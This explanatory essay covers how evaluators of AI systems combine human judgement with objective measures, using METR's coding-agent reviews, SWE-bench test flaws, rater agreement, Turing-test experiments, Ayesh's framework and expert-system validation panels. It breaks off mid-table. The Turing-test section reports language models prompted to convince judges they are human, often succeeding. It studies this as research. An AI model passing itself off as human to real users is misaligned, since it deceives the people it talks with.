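# Combining human judgement with objective measures when testing intelligent systems

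## Human judgement, objective measures and what a test has to specify

People who test intelligent systems, such as chess programs, chatbots and robots, use two kinds of evidence. An objective measure is a quantity obtained by a fixed procedure that gives the same result whoever applies it, such as the number of tasks a system completes or the share of software tests its code passes. A human judgement is a rating, choice or verdict that one person gives and another competent person might give differently, such as whether an answer is helpful or code is fit to use. Many evaluations collect both, and the two can conflict about the same piece of work.

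METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a coding agent on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). One task called for a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several pieces. The agent's function passed the 26 test cases that the project's programmers had written for it. A reviewer then checked the code for five faults. The function worked, but the agent had written too few tests of its own, its documentation was below the project's standard, and its formatting and general code quality also fell short. The estimated repair time was 15 minutes.

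Across all the tasks, the agent passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time, yet none of the 15 submissions METR's staff reviewed was ready to add to the project's code without changes. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects, so the result is weak evidence on its own. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a larger study with maintainers as the judges, also found that more submissions passed the tests than the reviewers would merge.

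Someone still has to decide the verdict on the function. If a rule averages the test result (1) with the share of review points that the code met (1 in 5), the function scores 0.6. If the rule requires a pass on both, the function fails. A project manager might instead look at the 15 minutes of repair and conclude that the agent had done most of the job. A formula or procedure that turns judgements and measures into one result or decision is called a combination rule. Aladdin Ayesh, whose proposal comes up in the next section, has called for a formal balance between the two kinds of testing.

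### Two meanings of "subjective"

The word "subjective" has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a result comes from a person's judgement, or that the thing measured is an experience, such as satisfaction or mental effort. Aviation research has examples of both. An instructor who rates a pilot's landing gives a subjective rating of an event that instruments could also record. A pilot who rates how hard the flight felt is reporting an experience. A researcher who infers the pilot's effort from heart rate has an objective measure of a subjective experience, and such measures often differ from what pilots report.

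The difference affects how to interpret disagreement. When two instructors rate the same landing differently, one of them may simply be wrong, and their low agreement is a defect that training or a clearer rating form could reduce. Two pilots who report different workloads on the same flight may both be right, so their disagreement may be a finding.

### Judgement inside objective measures

A fixed procedure gives the same score whoever applies it, but people choose the procedure and its tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method), consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company selected them by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and dropping those with faulty tests or unclear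 descriptions. Scoring automatically, without human judges, narrows the choice of tasks further. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatically scorable tasks tend to be less open-ended and to have less need for "sensible value judgments".

Reference answers are a second place where judgement enters. In SWE-bench Verified, the standard of correctness is a set of tests that a programmer originally wrote to check one particular fix. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers on each, and found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. One problem concerned a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. (The auditors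 picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not carry over to all 500.)

OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200. The count of faulty tasks therefore depended on who reviewed them. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

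Testers also choose the pass mark. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model's success rate crosses 50%. Transformer notes that a pass mark of 80% gives much shorter horizons, although they grow at a similar rate. The results also depend on how analysts handle the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, while the trend's doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

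The measures are still objective, because once the tasks, answers and pass mark are set, two people who run the procedure get the same result. The judgement goes into choosing the tasks, answers and pass mark, and a reader of the score seldom sees those choices being made.

### Why some results need judges

*Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents* (Bryson, Lowe and Stein, 2000) explains why better procedures cannot replace human judges in tests of robots, virtual characters and other agents of animal-like complexity. A program that calculates something has a final output that is right or wrong, but an agent acts continuously, and the number of possible orderings of its actions grows so fast that nobody can usually establish which behaviour would have been best. The agent's environment and its developers' skill also vary, so a good result may reflect an able designer more than a good method.

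Bryson and colleagues take their remedy from experimental psychology. Testers run each system many times under varied conditions, and treat a difference between systems as real only if it outweighs the variation among each system's own runs. Testing social behaviour also requires human judges, because sociability comes in degrees and the criteria for it differ between societies. Bryson and colleagues call for measurement over a population of judges, because one person's opinion that a conversation is lifelike is weak evidence when nobody knows how typical that person is.

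Uncertainty about the best behaviour is a reason to sample, but not to use human judges. Nobody knows the optimal way to play robot football, for example, but the score is still an objective measure. Judges become necessary when no procedure captures the criterion itself, such as "lifelike" or "acceptable". Langley and Messina (2004), in *Experimental Studies of Integrated Cognitive Systems*, also treated such systems as difficult to evaluate and looked for measures that could characterise their behaviour.

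Evaluators still face the difficulty they had with those early agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's recent evaluations of public models, in which some tasks had no answer key. In one such task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, which a test suite probably could not have established.

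Software engineers draw a related distinction between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is the right system for its users. The 26 test cases verified the agent's text function, while the reviewer's question of whether the project would want this code was closer to validation. The `get_annotation` problem is the reverse case, in which a program could serve its users well and still fail verification. If a project writes its formatting rules into a program that checks them, part of the reviewer's objection becomes a matter of verification, but human judges still have to assess any requirements that nobody has managed to write down.

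### Reliability

Once there are several judges, testers need to know how far they agree. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. The obvious statistic, the percentage of agreement, flatters raters who both give the same answer most of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each sort the same 100 answers into good and bad:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
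|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Rater A: bad** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 70 answers good. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "good" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both "bad" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

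κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

The raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. On this scale, perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Bryson and colleagues mistakenly put chance at −1, a value that would require two raters to each split their answers evenly and disagree on every item.

The same 80% agreement can come with a much lower kappa. If each rater calls 90 of 100 answers good and they agree on 80, all of them good, then chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11. The raters never agree that an answer is bad, and readers can't tell this from the percentage alone.

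Categories such as "good" and "excellent" cause a further problem, because raters draw the lines between them in different places. Two people may agree that one system is twice as pleasant as another and still choose different categories. Magnitude estimation, a technique from the study of perception, uses no categories. A rater gives the first item any number and scores later items in proportion to it. In an example that Bryson and colleagues take from research on how acceptable sentences sound, a rater gives the first sentence 8, the next 4 and the third 32. The experimenter divides each score by the first and records 1, 0.5 and 4. Another rater who wrote 100, 50 and 400 would produce the same record. The method removes differences in the scales that people use, but not real differences of opinion.

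### Validity

Raters can agree and still be measuring the wrong thing. If two raters prefer longer answers, their kappa may be high even though their ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. Validity is how far a test measures what its makers say it measures, and it matters as much for objective measures as for human judgements.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of this matter for language models. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model screened these for relevance, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed them by hand to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark. The reviewers recorded each article's phenomenon (the ability or quality under test), task, scoring method and claims. For example, in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the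 phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the score is the share of answers that match the reference exactly.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", as contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid.

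These counts also depend on human judgement. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and average agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the number of answer options. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the reviewers agreed on about 76 of every 100 papers. The broad pattern is still credible with that much disagreement, but the figures are not reliable to the decimal place.

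Bean and colleagues examined how benchmarks were designed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined the scores. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things, but often they did not. For example, when models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the ranking was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

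A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching or a language model as grader) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two measures can therefore agree merely because they share a scoring format, which is a reason for caution before combining them. Desai and colleagues do not treat every weak correlation as a failure, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently.

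### The five parts of a test specification

A test specification is a written statement of what the testers observe, who judges, what result they expect, how they combine the results and how they check the combination. In METR's 2025 study of the coding agent, these parts were as follows.

| Part | In the 2025 study |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent's code for 18 tasks, and its results on the projects' tests |
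| Judges | METR staff, who reviewed 15 submissions |
| Expected result | All tests pass; the reviewer finds none of five faults |
| Combination rule | Any one fault rules out merging; test results and review verdicts stand side by side, with no joint score |
| Check | No comparison with maintainers' decisions; METR made one in 2026, on other tasks |

The entry for judges should include what they know as well as their job title, because that knowledge can change their answers. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. For all eight types of change, they were less willing when an AI had written the code. For refactoring, which tidies code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. These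 are stated attitudes, not actual decisions, but they explain why METR did not tell its maintainers who had written the code they were reviewing.

The strongest check compares a test's results with an external criterion, which is an outcome outside the test, such as whether a project goes on to use the code. Few evaluations have such a criterion. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the articles in their sample compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

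## The Turing test and proposals to divide its verdict into factors

The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, has no external criterion, because the British mathematician Alan Turing offered it as a replacement for the question it seems to answer, whether machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called that question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts, and proposed a game instead.

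The Turing test began as a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator exchanges written messages with them and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now widely treated as standard, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine, both presented as human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person.

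Turing specified a typed conversation, which hides the machine's appearance and voice, but left much of the rest of the test open. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, point out that he suggested a length of five minutes but did not settle whether the judges should be experts or laypeople, or what incentives they should have. He also gave more than one standard of success. When he asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part in the imitation game, he was comparing the machine with a human player. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which a machine could fulfil by fooling three judges in ten. Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard, which requires that the judges do no better than chance.

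| Part | Turing, 1950 | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typed conversation, about five minutes | Typed chat with a person and a program at once, for five minutes and later for 15 |
| Judges | An "average interrogator" | Students and online participants |
| Expected result | Judges err as often as when a man plays | Judges pick the human no more often than chance |
| Combination rule | None stated | Share of games in which judges chose the program, tested against 50% |
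| Check | None | A weak program that judges ought to detect; repetition with new judges |

Turing may have wanted the result to depend on the judges. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. On that view, the judge's reaction is part of what the test measures. If intelligence belongs to the machine alone, the reaction is evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the judge was reacting to.

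### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 of its undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge used a split screen to chat with two witnesses at once, a human and a program, in messages of up to 300 characters. Longer replies from the programs came after longer delays. The judge then chose one witness as the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. A typical round had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

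Some earlier experiments used a two-party version, in which the judge met a single witness and decided whether it was human. A judge who tends to say "human" will pass many machines in this version. The three-party version makes the judge choose between a machine and a real person. In that version, judges had detected older language models more than 90% of the time.

The programs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. One gave the program some background and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. The other also told it to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The figures below are win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human.

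| Program | Student judges | Prolific judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. But judges who guess or pay no attention also produce a rate of 50%, so the experiment included ELIZA to rule that out. The judges picked the human over ELIZA about three times in four, so they could at least detect a poor imitation.

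The verdict also depends on sample size. A win rate may not differ significantly from 50% either because the program is convincing or because there were too few games. Among the Prolific judges, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of 76 games, which does not differ significantly from chance, but the same rate over about 110 games would. LLaMa passed among the students with 49 wins in 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. A better rule would state in advance how close to 50% a program has to come and test whether it does.

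The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona does not have this problem, since its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, but it raises a different one. Judges who choose the machine 73% of the time can tell the two witnesses apart but mislabel them. Jones and Bergen accept that this is, in one sense, a failure of indistinguishability. They reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a program can seem more human than most people, much as it might write better poetry than most people.

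They later ran a third experiment in which every game lasted 15 minutes, with 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA both did worse than they had with Prolific judges in the shorter games, so extra time may help judges a little. Even so, the judges did no better than chance against either language model.

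### What the persona changed

GPT-4.5's win rate was twice as high with the persona as without it. The extra instructions changed the model's manner, which the judges responded to, but did not give it more knowledge or better reasoning. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a far less capable system.

The judges' questions fit this reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some could name no reason beyond a feeling. Several people took ELIZA for the human because it was unhelpful, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be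 so rude". Judges who chose a witness as the human because it did not know something were right more often than most.

Jones and Bergen conclude that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI. The results can therefore change when people's ideas change, even if the machines stay the same. They can also differ between groups of judges. All six programs did worse with student judges, who could ask about slang or lunch spots on campus and were more likely to ask logic and maths questions.

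One could object that a program that needs coaching has not really passed. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They add that a superficial trick might make a program plausible, but that to win, it has to seem more human than an actual person. These replies are a fair defence of the claim that the programs passed, but they give less support to the idea that passing indicates intelligence. The human witnesses also had no comparable coaching, and Jones and Bergen allow that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests more narrowly that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

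GPT-4.5 passed or failed in these experiments depending on its instructions, so a test specification should include the instructions in its description of the system under test.

### A statistical model of the judge

A judge may fail to spot a machine because its writing is indistinguishable from a person's, or because the judge misses the many differences that are there. A pass rate alone cannot separate these two causes. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated them by measuring the texts as well as collecting the verdicts.

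The study used written answers, with no live conversation. People and GPT models had answered questions about the Strange Stories, short scenes used in psychology in which a character lies, jokes or misunderstands. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, so that no judge could spot the machine by its mistakes, and paired each machine answer with a human one. Each person judged one pair, with 1,904 people seeing a GPT-4 answer and another 1,920 seeing a GPT-5 answer. Half had to identify the answer written by a human, and half the one written by an AI. GPT-4 also judged the pairs with GPT-4 answers, and GPT-5 judged those with GPT-5 answers.

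The researchers then scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition, detail and emotional language. Software measured most of these, and an experimenter marked repetition and factual errors by hand. For each pair they calculated the differences *d*₁ to *d*₁₂ between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

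P(judge takes the first answer as human) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₁₂d₁₂))

Each weight *w* measures how strongly a feature swayed the judges towards "human" or "AI", and *b* accounts for a general preference for the first answer. Fitting the same kind of model to the true authorship gives a second set of weights, which describes how the texts actually differed. The cosine similarity of the two sets measures how well a judge used the evidence. It is 1 if the judge weighted the features in the right proportions, about 0 if the judge's weights were unrelated to the true ones, and −1 if the proportions were right but every sign was reversed.

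Using only the 12 features, the model of true authorship separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93% accuracy, so the texts did contain evidence of who wrote them. People used that evidence much less effectively. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, those looking for the AI answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. Those looking for the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5.

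Part of the decline came from the judges' habit of treating length as a sign of AI. This had worked for GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. The judges still gave substantial weight to length, and their similarity score when looking for the human answer fell from 0.70 to 0.35. People who often used chatbots relied on the newer signs, at least when they had to find the AI answer.

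GPT-4 was a worse judge than people. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked which one an AI wrote or which one a human wrote, so it did worse than chance on the second question. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both questions, with a similarity of 0.92, but its explanations matched its choices less well than people's did. The match between the reasons it gave and the weights behind its choices was only 0.30. For example, it reported treating greater detail as a sign of AI, but its choices showed the opposite. Anyone who plans to rely on a judge's stated reasons can check them with the same comparison.

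This experiment doesn't directly explain Jones and Bergen's results, because nobody had told the models to write like a person and the judges could not ask questions. The 12 features also came from the judges' explanations, so the texts may differ in ways that no judge mentioned. The method adds a way to tell whether a pass depends more on the machine or the judge. In this experiment, most of the evidence was available, but the judges did not use it.

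In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo makes the more radical argument for a transition from human to machine judges. GPT-5's scores suggest that machines could judge well whether a text differs from human writing, but a company that wants to know whether its customers would notice the difference still has to ask people.

### Ayesh's case for naming the measures

In *Turing Test Revisited*, written in 2013 and posted online in 2019, the computer scientist Aladdin Ayesh of De Montfort University objects that Turing never said what the judge should look for. In one example, a judge asks about the weather. A reply that gives the temperature and the wind speed in knots sounds like a machine with sensors, but it could come from a person reading a weather station's display. A complaint about English weather, followed by a question in return, could come from a foreign visitor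 or from a program that changes the subject when it has no answer. The judge still has to reach a verdict, but it is unclear on what basis.

Ayesh's main argument starts from formal verification, in which engineers express a program and its requirements in logic and prove that the program meets them. Ayesh expects this to fail for systems that simulate human thought, because people do not reason in strict first-order logic, the usual language of such proofs, and a faithful simulation would be inconsistent and partly unpredictable. But much of cognition can still be observed, so Ayesh calls for a balance of subjective and objective testing, stated "in metrical form, i.e. what to be observed and expected". Ayesh considers the Turing test an attempt at this, but says it does not identify its subjective and objective measures.

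This criticism is correct about the 1950 paper, but later researchers have partly made up for the omission. Jones and Bergen classified the judges' reasons, and Zhao and colleagues estimated weights, to work out what the judges based their verdicts on. Both did this after the verdicts were in, whereas Ayesh wants the measures written down beforehand.

Laird, Wray and colleagues had similarly complained, in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, that the test is informal, imprecise and not designed for easy replication, and that it offers no intermediate steps for researchers to aim at. They separated concrete metrics, such as the time a system takes to solve a problem, from abstract ones, such as robustness, and considered how to tie the abstract ones to measurable behaviour an unsolved problem. Jones and Bergen's pre-registered and repeated experiments largely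 answer the complaint about replication, but the test still lacks intermediate steps. *Is the Turing test Still Relevant* adds them by changing whom the machine imitates, since a toddler or an animal can be an easier target than an adult expert. Ayesh instead proposes dividing intelligence itself into parts.

### The four levels and where they came from

The starting point was a table of factors in *Beyond the Turing test* by Alvarado, Adams and colleagues (2002). They wanted to replace a pass-or-fail verdict with tests of separate abilities that psychologists had already measured in people. Psychologists design such tests to reveal mental processes they cannot observe directly, so Alvarado and colleagues hoped the tests would show how a computer does a task as well as whether it succeeds.

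Ayesh calls the table an interesting attempt but finds several gaps in it. It treats the mind as separable from a body. Its account of learning concentrates on association and leaves out deliberately learning skills and the effect of emotion on memory. Its section on social cognition covers how a system represents itself and others, but omits communication. Ayesh drew up a revised list, then gave up on lists, arguing that any list will leave something out and that a fixed one cannot suit every type of intelligence.

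In place of the list, Ayesh proposes four broad levels, each building on the one below. Experience, the lowest, is the ability to feel and respond to things such as pain and pleasure, an ability animals share. Emergence is the organised behaviour that develops when social rules and interaction shape those responses. Expression is the ability to convey feelings and beliefs, and it ranges from the sounds of a robot dog to the conversation of a chatbot. Explanation is the highest level, and Ayesh thinks its most sophisticated form may border on consciousness. Testers would use these levels to build different tests for different systems.

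The empirical support comes from a writing workshop that used Sony's AIBO robotic toy dogs. Ayesh reports that the participants were cynical at first but ended up interacting happily with the robots, which signalled agreement and disagreement with coloured lights and movements of the ears and tail. Ayesh attributes the change to the robots' shape, behaviour and responses, and suggests that people perceive intelligence wherever they perceive life.

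This evidence is weak. Ayesh gives no figures and describes no comparison group, and the source is a technical report that was still under review. Participants might have warmed to any novelty after an hour, which could be tested by repeating the workshop with the lights and ears switched off. The observations also concern whether people would accept the robot as a pet, which is quite different from judging it intelligent. ELIZA's 23% shows that people may attribute human qualities to a very simple program.

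A more basic problem is that nobody could run a test from the framework as it stands. Ayesh provides no scale, so if two researchers graded a robot dog on expression, one might count its distinct signals while the other asked owners how well they understood it. There is also no rule for combining the dog's grades for expression and experience, and no score at which it would count as intelligent. Ayesh concedes that the framework lacks rules for turning it into actual tests and that the minimum amount of testing is an open issue, but doesn't discuss who the raters should be or how far they would need to agree. Ayesh had asked for a balance in metrical form, but moved from a table based on existing tests to four categories with no measurements attached.

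### Whether an objective test must be invalid

Ayesh goes further than the argument for balance, concluding that an objective test of cognitive systems would be invalid and that testing should become more subjective. This does not follow from the premises. If a system's behaviour varies, it may be impossible to prove that it will always act in a certain way, but testers can still sample the behaviour, as Bryson and colleagues proposed, and sampling is also an objective method.

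*A Turing Test for Computational and Associative Theories of Learning* describes an objective test of how well models imitate animal learning. The tester specifies the procedures that a model covers, takes a sample of them, and uses a statistic, rather than Turing's interrogator, to determine how hard it is to distinguish the model's responses from the animal's.

*An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (Jilk, 2021) shows what a more complete specification might contain. The questions are page-sized images, which may include sketches, and the answers are text. Graders score each answer from 0 to 100 against a written key, without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. A question is usable only if people average roughly 75% to 90% on it and different graders give similar scores. The system's designers must not have seen the questions, so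 they cannot program the answers in.

Jilk combines the results by Bayesian updating, which adjusts a starting level of confidence as evidence arrives. The starting level depends partly on the system's score on old questions and partly on an expert's opinion of whether its design looks general enough to cope with new ones. For a promising system, Jilk suggests 10% to 20%. Take 15%, and suppose that a system with human-level abilities would do well on a new set of questions 90% of the time and a lesser system 50% of the time. After a good result, confidence rises to

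(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.24

and after a bad one it drops to about 0.03. This matches Jilk's advice to raise confidence moderately after a success and cut it sharply after a failure. The 90% and 50% are invented for the example, though, and testers would have to agree on such figures before two of them could reach the same answer.

The protocol mixes judgement and measurement, although Jilk calls it objective. People grade the answers, and an expert's opinion helps set the starting level. This mixture, with a specified role for each, is closer to what Ayesh asked for than Ayesh's own framework is.

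### A program that passed IQ tests

Ayesh's suspicion that an objective test can miss intelligence altogether is better supported. The clearest example is a student project at Monash University in Australia. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the project's program, which was about 960 lines long and averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, where the average for people is about 100.

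The program used keywords, such as "number" and "sequence", to identify the type of question, and then applied a rule. For a series of numbers, it checked a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. For word puzzles, it searched a list of 25,143 words for, say, two letters that finish one word and start another, as "se" does in "wise" and "sent". It could do little else, and the experimenters retyped most of the questions into a form it could read. When it could not handle a multiple-choice question with *n* options, they gave it 1/*n* of a mark, the average score from guessing.

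The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It did well on tests that emphasise mathematics and patterns and badly on tests that require general knowledge or language. The average of 96 also depends on how the scores are combined. Eight of the 12 tests came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on those. If Eysenck's tests count as one source alongside the other four tests, the overall average drops to 83.

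The program's scores were objective measures, but few people would call it intelligent. Sanghi and Dowe attributed the difference to the examiner. An IQ test is a fixed list of questions with known answers, and giving one takes little intelligence. An interrogator in Turing's game can follow up a suspicious reply and change the subject without warning. Sanghi and Dowe therefore suggested that skill at judging could itself be a test of intelligence, which is close to the role Zhao and colleagues later gave GPT-4 and GPT-5.

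Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain why a test that works for people can fail on machines. Psychologists refined IQ tests on human populations, in which people who do well at number series also tend to do well at other mental tasks. Because of that correlation, a few puzzles can indicate a general ability. The correlation need not hold for machines, since a programmer can write code that solves only the puzzles. Replacing the solved puzzles with ones that are still hard for machines would not help, they argue, because the test would then only separate people from current machines, as the distorted-letter tests on websites do.

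The same difficulty affects any list of factors taken from human psychology, including the one that Ayesh revised. Alvarado and colleagues claimed only that a machine which fails tests of their factors is unlikely to manage the more complex thinking of people and animals, not that a machine which passes will manage it. Even this assumes that the simpler abilities come first, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that one can program a machine to fail the easy questions and excel at the hard ones.

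## Panels of experts rating rule-based expert systems

Ayesh offered no rule for combining judgements, but the computer scientists Rainer Knauf, Avelino Gonzalez, Klaus Jantke and colleagues had published one between 1997 and 2002 for testing expert systems, a narrower purpose than testing intelligence. Expert systems are programs that apply hand-written if-then rules to imitate a specialist. For example, a program that recommends wine might have a rule that grilled pork calls for a young red wine rich in tannin.

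In *A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity*, Jantke, Knauf and Abel (1997) accept the objection that the Turing test shows only whether a program can fool people. They keep Turing's idea of hiding who gave an answer, but ask specialists whether the answer is correct. They call the resulting number, from 0 to 1, the system's validity, although validity usually describes a test rather than the system being tested.

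### A target that nobody can look up

Let *I* be the set of possible inputs and *O* the set of possible outputs. The target relation *R* contains every pair of an input and an acceptable output. One input may have several acceptable outputs, just as a chess position may have several good moves. The relation *S* contains every pair of an input and an output that the system actually gives for it. Ideally *S* = *R*, but a user may settle for a system that gives only acceptable outputs (*S* ⊆ *R*) and gives at least one for every input that has one.

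Nobody can check these conditions directly, because nobody has a complete list of the pairs in *R*. If the developers had one, they would not have needed an expert system. The method therefore relies on a panel of *n* experts, each of whom knows a set of pairs *E*ᵢ. Knauf, Jantke and colleagues (1998), in *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation*, assume that the panel is jointly omniscient:

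*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ … ∪ *E*ₙ = *R*

No single expert on the panel has to know every acceptable answer, but every acceptable answer must be familiar to at least one of them, and none of them may mistake an unacceptable answer for an acceptable one. A program that recommends a sweet white wine with grilled pork may get credit if an expert wrongly thinks the two go together. It may also lose marks for recommending a rosé that suits the dish if nobody on the panel knows the pairing.

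Real panels will rarely meet this standard. Knauf and colleagues accept that a test can at best certify that a system is as competent as a particular panel. They add that any result holds only for the experts involved, the questions asked and the method of evaluating the answers, which is a good reason to include all three in a test specification.

### Choosing the cases and collecting the ratings

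*A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel, 2002) describes the complete method and illustrates the choice of test cases with the Ornithologist, a program whose 71 rules identify 65 types of bird from up to 14 inputs. The inputs have about 35 billion possible combinations, but most are equivalent, because the program's answer changes only at the values that appear in its rules. If the rules distinguish birds at lengths of 10 and 14 inches, testers need only those two lengths and a few others below, between and above them. An automatic procedure based on this idea produced 317 cases in which the program should name a bird and 1,063 in which it should not.

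Testers then use their judgement to rank the cases by criteria such as how serious an error would be, and drop the less important ones. Knauf and colleagues assumed that this would leave 345 of the 1,380 cases.

The system and all the experts solve every remaining case, although an expert may answer "don't know". Software removes the names and shuffles the answers. Each expert then marks every answer to a case as correct (1) or incorrect (0) and states whether they are sure (1) or unsure (0) of that mark. They may also decline to rate an answer. With three experts, each case has four answers and up to 12 ratings, and the experts unknowingly mark their own answers as well as the system's.

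An earlier evaluation of MYCIN, a medical expert system, used one panel to solve the cases and another to rate the answers. Knauf and colleagues use a single panel for both tasks because its ratings also provide evidence about the raters. *Validating Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Jantke, 1999) points out that experts differ in competence, self-image and bias for or against automation, and that the same person may know one part of a field better than another.

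### Estimating competence

The method estimates each expert's competence separately for every case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evidence about the expert | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|
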